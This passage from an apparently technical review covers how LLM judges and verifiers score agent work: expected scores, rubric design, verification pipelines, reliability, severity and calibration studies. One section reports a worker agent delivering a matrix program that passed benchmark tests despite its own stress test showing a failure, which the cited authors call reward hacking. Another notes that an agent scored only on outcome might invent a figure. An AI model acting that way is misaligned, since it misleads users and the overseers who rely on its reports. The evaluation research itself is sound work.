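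Evidence is mixed on whether the expected score is more accurate than the most likely mark. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted mark and write no text. With Jev, the expected score rounded to a whole mark matched human labels significantly more often than the most likely mark on four of seven sets of items, and never significantly less often. With Perplexity's Decider, the rounded score did better on two sets and worse on two. The comparison isn't exact, because only the most-likely-mark setup let the models answer "cannot assess". Rounding also discards the finer distinctions that are the main reason to use an expected score.

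Decision models are very cheap. Jev's most-likely-mark setup judged all nine sets in the study for $0.063, while three language-model judges cost between $1.84 and $20.59. Jev's setup was significantly less accurate than a language model in only 4 of 27 comparisons. But a decision model doesn't give reasons, so a worker can't tell from its marks what to fix.

### LLM-as-a-Verifier

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, combine the expected score with two kinds of averaging. Their verifier reads two attempts at the same task side by side and marks each on a 20-point scale, where 1 means incorrect, 10 borderline and 20 correct. It does this several times for each of several criteria, and the final score is the average of all the expected scores:

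R = (1 ÷ CK) × Σ s

where C is the number of criteria and K the number of repetitions. The model gives its marks as letters because a number such as 17 can take more than one token. The service that Kwok and colleagues used returned at most 20 probabilities per token, which limits the scale to 20 marks.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 had made two attempts to speed up a slow database query. Both new queries were faster. In the correct attempt, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results. In the other, it never made that comparison on the real database. Gemini 2.5 Flash noticed the difference but described it in mild terms, such as "slightly cleaner". Kwok and colleagues had it judge the pair 100 times with each method:

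| Method | Correct attempt scored higher | Tie | Wrong attempt scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed mark, 1–5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 1–5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 marks | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The expected score removes the ties but introduces errors. Tossing a coin for each of the 88 ties would have given about 56 correct choices, and the expected score on the same scale gave about 13 more. The printed mark never favoured the wrong attempt, so a developer who would rather have no verdict than a wrong one might prefer it.

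Kwok and colleagues also measured how often the verifier scored a successful attempt above a failed one on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Each part of the method added a few points:

- Increasing the number of score tokens from 1 to 20 raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%.
- Averaging 16 repetitions instead of using one raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%.
- Three criteria reached 75.2% to 76.4% separately and 78.3% together. They covered whether the attempt met the requirements, whether its output had the right format, and whether the logs were free of errors.

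Averaging repeated judgments reduces chance variation, but it can't correct an error that the judge makes every time. A single expected score, calculated from the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible mark, was about as accurate as the average of 16 printed marks, so using the probabilities can save a lot of computation.

When the verifier chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each Terminal-Bench task, the share of tasks solved rose from 83.1% to 86.5%. Perfect choices would have raised it to 92.1%, so the verifier achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, choosing among attempts by three models solved 78.2% of tasks, compared with 76.8% for the best of the three alone.

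The method needs a model that reveals its token probabilities, and some leading models don't. Kwok and colleagues offer a two-stage workaround for these. The scores are also poor measures of absolute quality because the verifier judges each attempt next to a rival. To compare attempts i and j, the method rescales their scores to between 0 and 1 and converts the difference into a preference:

P(i over j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)))

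Since the difference can't exceed 1, the preference always falls between 0.27 and 0.73. This may partly explain why the method's scores clustered around 0.5 when Sun and colleagues used it as the score-only verifier in their comparison. If those scores are average preferences, as the setup suggests, they would cluster there even with a confident judge. The scores can still rank attempts, but a score of 0.5 wouldn't mean that an attempt was half right.

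### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

A verifier with five criteria can call the model once for each criterion or once with the whole rubric. Separate calls should limit halo, where one overall impression influences scores that are meant to be independent. However, the model then has to read the question, the evidence and the answer five times.

Rao and Callison-Burch compared the two approaches on 5,003 judgments with human labels, from student chemistry answers and learner essays to chatbot replies. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which gave 27 comparisons across nine sets of items. Accuracy differed significantly in only four:

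| Judge and items | Change in accuracy with the whole rubric |
|---|---|
| Luna, learner essays | +5.9 points |
| Gemini, learner essays | +6.1 points |
| Luna, answers to everyday questions | −5.3 points |
| Gemini, assistant replies | −4.5 points |

In 16 other comparisons, the two approaches were within five points of each other, and the remaining seven were inconclusive. After the main correction for making 27 comparisons, only the two gains on essays remained significant. Accuracy on the essays was still low, at about 20% for Luna and 36% for Gemini. When the essays were excluded, none of the three judges showed a clear overall difference.

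Judging the whole rubric at once reduced the number of calls from 5,003 to 1,021 but cut costs by only 45% for Luna, 44% for Gemini and 19% for DeepSeek. Most of the cost came from the text the judges produced, and they had to reason about every criterion either way. A failed call also loses more judgments when it covers the whole rubric. Five failed DeepSeek calls lost 24 judgments, whereas nine failed calls lost nine when each call judged a single criterion.

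These results support a single call as the default for short answers, which Anthropic also settled on for its research system. They are weaker evidence for long reports, since the longest item with graded criteria had 1,114 words. Kwok and colleagues got a gain from using three criteria instead of one, but they didn't compare separate calls with a single call, so their result doesn't contradict the case for a single call.

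### A verdict computed from checks

In all of these methods, a model chooses the mark. In Sun and colleagues' Agent-as-a-Verifier, models write and run checks, and an ordinary program works out the verdict from the results:

1. A model breaks the worker's account into claims and records which claims depend on which.
2. Another model lists what the finished result must satisfy. It sees the task and the starting files but not the worker's answer, so the worker can't narrow its own goal.
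3. A critic looks for a wrong result that would pass every check, or a correct one that would fail.
4. For each check, one model proposes a procedure, another runs it, and a third reviews the evidence.
5. The program applies fixed rules to the reviewed results.

The rules for the final result are, in simplified form:

| Verdict | When the program gives it |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every check holds on conclusive evidence, and at least one examined the result itself |
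| Supported | Every check holds, but some of the evidence is limited |
| Partial | Every check that ran holds, but at least one was impossible to run |
| Not verified | A check failed to complete, or the only evidence is the worker's own record |
| Refuted | Conclusive evidence shows that the result breaks a mandatory requirement |

For the bus-lane question, the mandatory requirements might be that the answer gives the effect on journey times, gives the cost, and makes only claims that the sources support. An advisory requirement might be to mention effects on other people, such as shopkeepers. The worker's answer meets the first two mandatory requirements, but claims 2 and 4 break the third, so the verdict is "refuted". If the worker deletes both claims, the verdict becomes "partial", because the program treats an unmet advisory requirement like a check that couldn't be run. Under these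 rules, one invented claim is enough to refute an answer, whereas an average score could still be high if three other claims were good.

In the comparison described earlier, this verifier failed to rank a successful run first on six of the 36 tasks, half as many as LLM-as-a-Verifier with the same underlying model. On two of the six, it accepted a failed run because its checks relied on files that the worker had altered. On another two, it rejected the only successful run because it read the task too literally. For example, one task named three software libraries, and the verifier rejected a program that also imported a standard Python module. On the last two, it failed because the decisive check was impossible to run.

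The verifier also found a fault in a worker's fast program for a matrix calculation, which had passed all of the benchmark's official tests. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found one, with entries of very different sizes, for which the program's result broke the condition stated in the task. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking. The fault could also be an ordinary bug, but the worker delivered the program even though the worker's own stress test had shown a similar failure.

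#### Results inside a working agent

Sun and colleagues also had an agent submit claims to the verifier while working. When the verifier refuted a claim, it gave the agent a counterexample. On the first two benchmarks in the table, the system sent the agent back to work up to three times if the agent tried to finish without a verdict.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with verifier | Solved only with verifier | Solved only alone |
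|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 | 6 |
| CyberGym (software vulnerabilities) | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 | 3 |

On one mathematics problem, the agent's answer differed from the correct one by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for a numerical comparison to detect. The verifier showed by analysis that the answer was wrong, and the agent corrected it.

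Across the three benchmarks, the agent solved 30 tasks only with the verifier and 9 only without it, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. But the verifier increased running time about tenfold, and the agent working alone didn't get the same extra time, so some of the gain may come from longer work rather than the checks. Each setup also attempted each task only once.

Checking a finished run is also slow. It took tens of minutes, while producing the run took about three minutes and cost $0.02. LLM-as-a-Verifier takes a few seconds per comparison.

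Even with fixed rules, the verdict depends on the model, because models still write the checks and review the evidence. In one task, the worker had to find the fifth-closest document to a query and chose the wrong one. GPT-5.6 Luna, as verifier, compared the answer with the worker's own calculation and marked it "verified". The stronger GPT-5.6 Terra limited its verdict to what the record showed and returned "partial". Terra still made some of Luna's other mistakes, including the rejection over the Python module.

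### Separate scores for process and outcome

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* describes the Universal Verifier, which evaluates agents that operate websites by clicking and typing. The verifier gives a process score from 0 to 1 for how well the agent worked, and a yes or no for whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

process score = points earned ÷ points available on the criteria that apply

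The process and outcome scores can differ when something outside the agent's control gets in the way. An agent that finds the right product but can't log in because it has no password can earn full marks for process, even though the user doesn't get the product. The verifier doesn't deduct process points for sold-out products or closed businesses, but it does for choosing the wrong product, giving up after one attempt or claiming success without evidence. When GPT-5 attempted one set of web tasks, the verifier judged the process successful on 63.5% of them and the outcome successful on 39.9%.

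In the bus-lane case, a worker that searched thoroughly for passenger numbers and reported finding none would deserve full marks for process on that point, even though the reader still wouldn't know whether more people took the bus. If the worker received only the outcome score, it might invent a figure in response.

The developers learned several rules for writing rubrics, and say that better rubrics accounted for roughly half of the improvement in the verifier's agreement with people:

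- Write the rubric from the task alone. A model that writes and scores it in one call tends to fit the criteria to what the agent did.
- Remove requirements that the user never stated, since they penalise agents that did what the user wanted.
- Count each mistake once. If the bus-lane worker misread the cost as $1.6 million, it would also get the cost per minute saved wrong and say that the scheme stayed within budget. Overlapping criteria would penalise the same misreading three times.
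- Allow for conditions. If a user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones when the shop has no organic ones, only one of the two criteria should count.
- Select evidence for each criterion separately. The verifier rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones, so an important image from the middle of a long run doesn't get lost.

A separate step checks for side effects that no rubric could list in advance, such as the agent buying a warranty the user didn't ask for. The system can repeat the scoring to reduce chance variation, then take the median process score and a majority vote on the outcome.

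The developers compared the outcome verdicts with human labels for 106 runs, alongside two older verifiers:

| Verifier and model | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

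Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The developers attribute the improvement to the verifier's design, but the newer model also contributed, roughly halving WebVoyager's false-accept rate before any change in design.

The Universal Verifier is also strict and rejected almost a third of the successful runs. Judging by the figures, only about 17 of the 106 runs were successful, so the false-reject rates are imprecise. Failures were so common that about four in ten of the runs the verifier accepted were failures, despite its low false-accept rate.

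On 140 other runs that the developers' own experts labelled, kappa was 0.64 for outcome, with a false-accept rate of 1% and a false-reject rate of 32%. These figures may overstate the verifier's accuracy because the developers used the same runs to improve it.

People also found these judgments hard. On the 106 runs, agreement between human annotators was 0.53 to 0.57 for outcome and 0.36 to 0.45 for process. The verifier's agreement with the combined human labels was similar, at 0.58 and 0.43. When annotators saw the verifier's verdict and reasons, they changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments, nearly always from success to failure. The verifier had pointed out faults they had missed, although some annotators may have deferred to it.

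One expert spent three weeks building the verifier and wrote about 2,000 lines of prompts. The verifier's kappa on the 140 runs peaked at about 0.7. The developers also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same design principles and had it write the prompts from scratch. Kappa levelled off at about 0.55 after roughly a day of small, cautious changes. When the model started from the expert's prompts instead, it improved on the expert's best result.

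## How reliable the scores are and whether they measure five different things

A usefulness score of 3 for the bus-lane answer can mislead in four ways. The same verifier might give a 2 or a 4 if it read the answer again. Careful human readers might disagree with it. The verifier might mark every answer a point lower than people do. Or the 3 might reflect something other than usefulness, such as how fluent the answer sounds. Each possibility needs its own test:

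- Reliability: does the score stay the same when the verifier judges the same answer again?
- Agreement: does the verifier reach the same verdicts as people?
- Severity: does the verifier steadily score lower or higher than other judges do?
- Validity: does the score follow the quality it is supposed to measure?

A verifier that gave every answer a 3 would be perfectly reliable, but its scores would not distinguish good answers from bad ones.

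### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of verdicts that match. However, two judges who pass almost everything will usually match whether or not they read the answers. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose a verifier judges ten answers twice and gives 16 passes and 4 fails in total. The two runs disagree on two answers, so the observed disagreement is 20%. If the 20 verdicts were paired at random, about a third of the pairs would disagree. Alpha is about 1 − 0.20/0.33, or 0.4, even though the runs agreed 80% of the time. With ten passes and ten fails, the same two disagreements would give an alpha of about 0.6, because chance would produce more disagreement. On a numerical scale, alpha can also treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

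*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) takes an alpha of 0.8 as the usual threshold for good agreement. Even human judges can fall well short of this. On MT-Bench, where judges choose the better of two chatbot answers, humans agreed with one another 83% of the time, but their alpha was only 0.48.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models on the same benchmark. The models matched human preferences 79% to 85% of the time, with kappas between 0.38 and 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between the percentages and the kappas to chance agreement, but chance explains only part of it, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77 if a third of verdicts matched by chance. The percentages leave out comparisons that people called a tie, while the kappas apparently include them, so the models probably do much worse on ties.

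People agree only moderately with each other on MT-Bench, so no judge could agree with them much better. On JudgeBench, where the labels reflect whether an answer is objectively correct, the same models' kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. That a model agrees well with people's preferences is therefore weak evidence that it can check facts.

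#### Why to report errors for each criterion

A single agreement figure also doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) constructed short answers to science questions, each with a ten-point checklist, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each answer contained each point. On the 180 answers with readable verdicts, it was wrong 4.72% of the time, but it accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected 0.1% of those that were present.

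In one case, an answer about refrigerators said that expansion cools the refrigerant but never mentioned a valve. The judge still gave it credit for the expansion valve. A verifier that makes this kind of mistake will overstate coverage, which can't be detected from an overall accuracy of 95%.

Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a developer could remove many errors by rewriting a few lines. Zhu therefore recommends reporting false-accept and false-reject rates for each checklist line. A verifier with five criteria would need at least a separate pair of rates for each criterion. The rates from this experiment apply to one judge and artificial answers. In the TREC 2024 tests, GPT-4o was stricter than people at a similar matching task, so whether a judge is too strict or too lenient can change with the model and the prompt.

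Calculating these rates requires answers with known correct verdicts, so developers may prefer statistics that don't need them. Zhu shows that one such statistic, KR-20, can mislead. It measures how consistently the lines of a checklist rank the answers. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so the low value gave no information about the judge's errors. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

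### Repeating the same judgment

Studies of whether judges give the same verdict when rerun seem to contradict each other. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each on MT-Bench and got alphas of 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. The most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61% of cases. Norman and colleagues repeated the test with 17 models and got alphas above 0.9 for 15 of them.

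Much of the difference comes from temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one. Haldar and Hockenmaier used 0.6, while Norman and colleagues used 0, at which a model nearly always picks the most likely token. The two studies used different models, but some were closely related. Llama 3.1 70B had an alpha of 0.27 at temperature 0.6, and Llama 3.3 70B had an alpha of 0.95 at temperature 0.

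A high temperature can greatly affect individual verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a verdict had an average 13.6% chance of changing on another run at a temperature of 1.0. But about 28% of the questions had high rates of change and needed 15 or more repetitions for the result to be 90% dependable.

Setting the temperature to 0 makes the verdicts more consistent but hides how close each decision was. Haldar and Hockenmaier also say that it makes judges less accurate, but their evidence is weak. On a test of whether summaries matched their sources, balanced accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than the normal variation between runs. Taking a majority vote over three runs at the higher temperature raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Repeating a judgment at a moderate temperature therefore improves accuracy slightly and shows which answers are borderline.

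#### Stable verdicts that depend on the order

A judge can also be consistent because it makes the same mistake every time. Norman and colleagues presented each pair of answers in both orders and counted how often the verdict changed:

| Judge | Alpha across repeats, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
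| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Average of 17 judges | 0.944 | 9.9% | 17.3% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study and also the most sensitive to the order of the answers. Running the same prompt again can't reveal this sensitivity, because the order stays the same. A verifier that scores a single answer avoids this problem, but its scores could still depend on the order of the sources or criteria. A developer can test for this by shuffling them between runs.

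Average scores also retain some variation. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates that differences between systems on several benchmarks had to exceed 0.41 to 1.24 points on a 0–5 scale to be distinguishable from noise. The median improvement among the published results it examined was 0.28 points. If a team changes its worker and average usefulness rises from 3.4 to 3.6, the increase may therefore be due to chance. Comparing the old and new answers directly, as the paper's title suggests, may detect smaller differences if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

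### Severity in an audit of 12 essay judges

The most detailed study of severity comes from education, where researchers have long known that some examiners mark more harshly than others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied the standard tests for human examiners to 12 language models from four providers. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data.

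The judges scored 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 were practice essays in Portuguese for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which awards up to 200 points on each of five criteria. The other 1,400 were in English, and two trained people had marked each one. Every judge scored every essay at least three times, except for one model that had no English scores because its provider withdrew access partway through.

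On the Brazilian essays, which were marked out of 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. Yet the two models' scores correlated similarly with the human marks, at 0.50 and 0.53, and all 12 judges fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation ignores differences in severity, so a developer who chose a judge by correlation alone could end up with either a lenient or a very harsh one.

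On the English essays, every judge was harsher than the trained examiners. The averages of the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 15% to 33% of the score range, while the two human examiners differed by about 1%. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with the gap between two people exaggerates the contrast, so Sunkavalli also compared the typical spread, which was still 8 to 15 times larger among the models.

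#### New versions of the same judge

Replacing a judge with a newer version changed its severity in all five comparisons:

| Change of judge | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The changes went in both directions, even within the Sonnet family. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its students' average fall by 133 points even if their writing hadn't changed. Similarly, a product team that updates its verifier could think the answering agent has got worse when the new verifier is just scoring more harshly.

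#### What repetition can't correct

Nine of the judges gave dependable scores after one reading, and the other three after two. Most were still less accurate than a second human examiner. The best judge had a smaller error than the second examiner on only one of the four sets of English essays.

Temperature had little effect on how severely judges scored. Setting it to 0 removed 38% to 100% of the variation among repeated scores but changed a judge's average by at most 9 points out of 1,000.

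Two of Sunkavalli's predictions failed. Correcting for severity didn't demonstrably change which judges agreed best with people, although the test could have missed small changes. Sunkavalli also expected new versions to change in severity but agree with people as well as before, yet agreement also changed in four of the five cases. These results suggest severity matters most when a system compares a score with a fixed pass mark, and less when a developer is choosing between judges.

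#### How far the results carry over

The figure of 219 points can't serve as an estimate for verifiers, for three reasons. An essay judge mainly assesses language and argument, while a verifier also compares claims with sources and tool records. Sunkavalli limited the models to 100 tokens, which left no room to reason before scoring. The Brazilian marks came from practice websites that don't say who did the marking.

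Severity does vary on tasks closer to a verifier's. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models classify 600 answers as accurate or not. More detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and changing the model shifted it by up to 56.1 points. Accuracy rarely changed much, so a developer who tracked only accuracy could easily miss these shifts.

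### Calibrating a verifier against human scores

Calibrating a verifier means comparing its scores with people's scores on a sample of answers, then correcting for the difference. The simplest correction is to add a constant. If people's usefulness scores average 3.4 and the verifier's average 2.6 on the same answers, the developer adds 0.8 to each of the verifier's usefulness scores.

Sunkavalli tested how many human-marked essays calibration needs. Without calibration, the judges' typical error on the Brazilian essays was 191 points. Correcting the scores by a constant reduced the error to 167 points when the constant was based on 10 human-marked essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Adjusting the spread of the scores as well as their average reduced it to 154. A small sample therefore achieved most of the possible improvement, but a large error remained because the judges also disagreed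 with people about individual essays. Even after calibration with 100 essays, the harshest of the cheap judges put 26% of essays on the wrong side of a pass mark of 600.

A constant correction also fails if severity depends on quality. On two of the four English sets, the judges were harshest on the best essays. A third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Severity also changed when Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones, so a correction for one rubric may not work for another. The sample should use the same rubric, prompt and kind of answer as the product.

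For groundedness and coverage, adding a constant makes little sense, because the scores come from yes-or-no verdicts. The false-accept and false-reject rates can correct an average instead:

true share = (observed share − false-accept rate) ÷ (1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate)

Suppose a verifier marks 80% of claims as supported across a month of answers. In a sample checked by humans, it accepted 30% of unsupported claims and rejected 5% of supported ones. The corrected share of supported claims is (0.80 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30 − 0.05), or 77%. The correction helps with monthly statistics, but it doesn't identify which claims the verifier got wrong in a particular answer.

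Estimating the false-accept rate takes many unsupported claims. If 5% of claims are unsupported, a random sample of 100 will contain about five of them, which is far too few. Even a verifier that caught all 30 unsupported claims in a sample could plausibly have a true false-accept rate as high as 10%. A developer should therefore add known failures to the sample. The developer should also have two people judge some of the answers, to measure how well people agree.

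When the model behind a verifier changes after calibration, the developer can have the new version score the same sample of answers to check whether its scores differ. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays. For yes-or-no criteria, the number of answers needed would depend on how often the verdicts change.

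Developers sometimes replace human reviewers with a panel of model judges, but the panel may have fewer independent opinions than members. *Ask Which, Not How Good* found that, after adjusting for differences in how judges use the scale, models from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as models from the same family. Even a diverse panel can be too harsh or too lenient as a whole.

### Whether a score responds to the right changes

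A valid score should change when the quality it measures changes, and stay the same otherwise. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn these two requirements into measures:

invariance = harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged ÷ all harmless edits

sensitivity = meaningful edits that change the verdict ÷ all meaningful edits

A judge needs both invariance and sensitivity. As Chen and colleagues point out, a thermometer stuck at one reading is perfectly invariant, but it is useless. So is a judge that changes its verdict after every edit, even though it is perfectly sensitive.

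Chen and colleagues applied this to whether a claim goes further than its evidence. One model made small edits to sentences, and a model from another family checked that each edit changed only what it was meant to. Three people who didn't know which sentence was the original then decided whether the edited version claimed more. This left 246 edits that should change the verdict and 96 that shouldn't, such as changes of format or word order. Seven judges from other model families scored the sentences. Chen and colleagues chose the cut-off between verdicts so that every judge had an invariance of at least 0.90.

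Average invariance was 0.945, but average sensitivity was only 0.319, so the judges missed about two-thirds of the changes that mattered. Sensitivity ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most judges were small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better. Some judges may also have detected a change without lowering the score enough to cross the cut-off.

#### Wider claims and stronger claims

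Take the sentence "The lane may have shortened morning journeys on route 12". There are two ways to make it claim too much:

- Wider: "The lane may have shortened morning journeys on every route."
- Stronger: "The lane shortened morning journeys on route 12."

The judges noticed 38.3% of the edits that made a claim wider and 26.2% of those that made it stronger. All seven judges showed a difference in this direction, though for one it was tiny. The results for each type of edit were:

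| Edit | Group | Share noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier, such as "some" to "most" | Wider | 44.5% |
| Extending the claim to another field | Wider | 44.5% |
| Turning one observation into a general rule | Wider | 35.8% |
| Extending the claim to a larger population | Wider | 29.9% |
| Removing the conditions under which the result held | Stronger | 37.9% |
| Adding an intensifier, such as "substantially" | Stronger | 23.5% |
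| Removing a hedge, such as "may" | Stronger | 21.0% |

The size of the edits doesn't explain the difference, because the typical edit changed sentence length by 5.0% for wider claims and 5.3% for stronger ones. Edits that widened a claim usually added words, and the judges slightly preferred longer sentences, which should have made the wider claims harder to catch. The stronger claims weren't harder to recognise in general either, since the human annotators agreed equally well about both groups.

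Chen and colleagues suggest that a demand for accuracy makes models narrow their claims but also sound more certain, though they did not test this. The table suggests a simpler explanation, that judges mainly check whether a claim and its source are about the same thing. A claim about "every route" doesn't match a source about route 12, whereas removing "may" leaves the route, the time of day and the direction of the change the same. Removing a condition seems to be an exception, but it also makes a claim cover more cases, so it could be grouped with edits such as "every route". The two types of edit that change only how certain a claim sounds have the lowest rates. This explanation also needs testing.

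Claim 2 of the bus-lane answer, "Buses across the city got much faster", overstates both where buses got faster and by how much. A verifier is more likely to flag "across the city" than "much". If the worker corrected only "across the city", the claim could pass while still overstating a gain of six minutes. A developer could have the verifier list the hedges and conditions in the source and check that the claim keeps each one, then measure whether this raises sensitivity without lowering invariance.

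#### Why agreement can hide the problem

Agreement with a public benchmark might not reveal low sensitivity, because surface features partly predict the benchmark's labels. On four public sets of paired answers, Chen and colleagues tested simple programs that saw only features such as length, punctuation and formatting. The programs picked the preferred answer 55% to 67% of the time, where chance is 50%, and the highest figure was for human votes on MT-Bench. On RewardBench, always choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time. A judge can therefore match some of the labels without assessing the content. The same could happen with a developer's own sample if most of the bad answers are short or untidy, so the sample should include polished answers with serious errors.

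### Five scores or one overall impression

All five scores could come from one overall impression, even if each looks reasonable by itself. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues tested for this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chatbot requests. Four judges compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict.

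The first test was whether judges score criteria such as completeness and style separately. If they do, some answers should score well on one and badly on the other. Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. They also used factor analysis, which estimates how many underlying qualities are needed to reproduce a set of scores. The criteria overlapped so heavily that they behaved almost like a single score. Conciseness was more distinct, but the judges largely ignored it in their overall verdicts.

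The second test examined whether the criterion scores explained the overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues fitted equations that predicted the verdict from the five scores, including equations in which criteria could interact, and calculated how much of the variation they explained:

| Judge | Variation in the overall verdict explained by the five scores |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55% |
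| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 48% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 39–40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 10–13% |

For the DeepSeek model without reasoning, the five scores were almost irrelevant to the verdict, so a developer would have learned very little from them about why an answer failed.

The two results seem to conflict, since a single impression behind all the criterion scores should also determine the verdict. Both can be true if single judgments vary a lot at random but the variation averages out when the judges rank whole systems. The unexplained part may also reflect real qualities that the rubric doesn't mention. All four judges are old models, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

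A later paper, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), treats the unexplained part as a bias to limit. The method pulls the scores towards the middle and adds random noise, so that a bias of known size will rarely move the results by more than a chosen amount. The adjusted scores correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings. The adjustment may discourage people from reading too much into small differences, but random noise can't make a verdict on one answer more accurate.

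#### Good answers can be good in several ways

Scores on different criteria can be highly correlated even if the judge assesses each one independently, so a high correlation doesn't prove that the judge is confusing them. A capable worker with good sources will tend to write answers that are both well grounded and complete, and a weak worker will tend to fail at both.

Sunkavalli's essay data supports this objection. The human marks for the five ENEM criteria correlated at 0.64 on average, within the models' range of 0.48 to 0.79. To isolate halo, Sunkavalli used a statistical model to remove the effects of each essay's overall quality, each judge's severity and each criterion's difficulty, then measured the correlation that remained.

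The first comparison suggested that halo was somewhat stronger in the models than in trained examiners, but the models had marked Portuguese essays and the examiners English ones. Sunkavalli then had the models score the same English essays as the examiners, on the same criteria. On both sets of essays, no model showed more halo than the more affected of the two examiners. The result depends heavily on how halo is calculated, and Sunkavalli considers the question open, so the evidence doesn't show that models are more prone to halo than trained examiners.

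Scoring each criterion in a separate call still reduced the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 among six inexpensive judges, five of which improved. When Feuer and colleagues scored criteria separately, the scores changed considerably, but the ranking of the systems stayed the same. Separate calls may therefore be more useful when a worker needs to know which quality to improve than when a developer only wants to rank systems.

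Criteria made up of specific checks can also produce scores that move in opposite directions. In the DRACO results, Perplexity's agent scored higher on accuracy with a newer model but lower on breadth and depth. These opposite changes would be unlikely if both scores for a report came from one overall impression of it.

#### Testing distinctness with small edits

A developer can avoid the problem of naturally related qualities by editing an answer so that only one of them changes. The table applies this to the bus-lane answer, using the counting rules from earlier sections:

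| Edit | Groundedness | Specificity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 2/4 | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Put the four claims in bullet points | 2/4 | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| "Buses across the city got much faster" becomes "Morning buses on route 12 got faster" | 3/4 | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| "Passenger numbers rose by 8%" becomes "Passenger numbers rose" | 2/4 | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| "The scheme cost $2.0 million" becomes "The scheme's budget was $1.6 million" | 2/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

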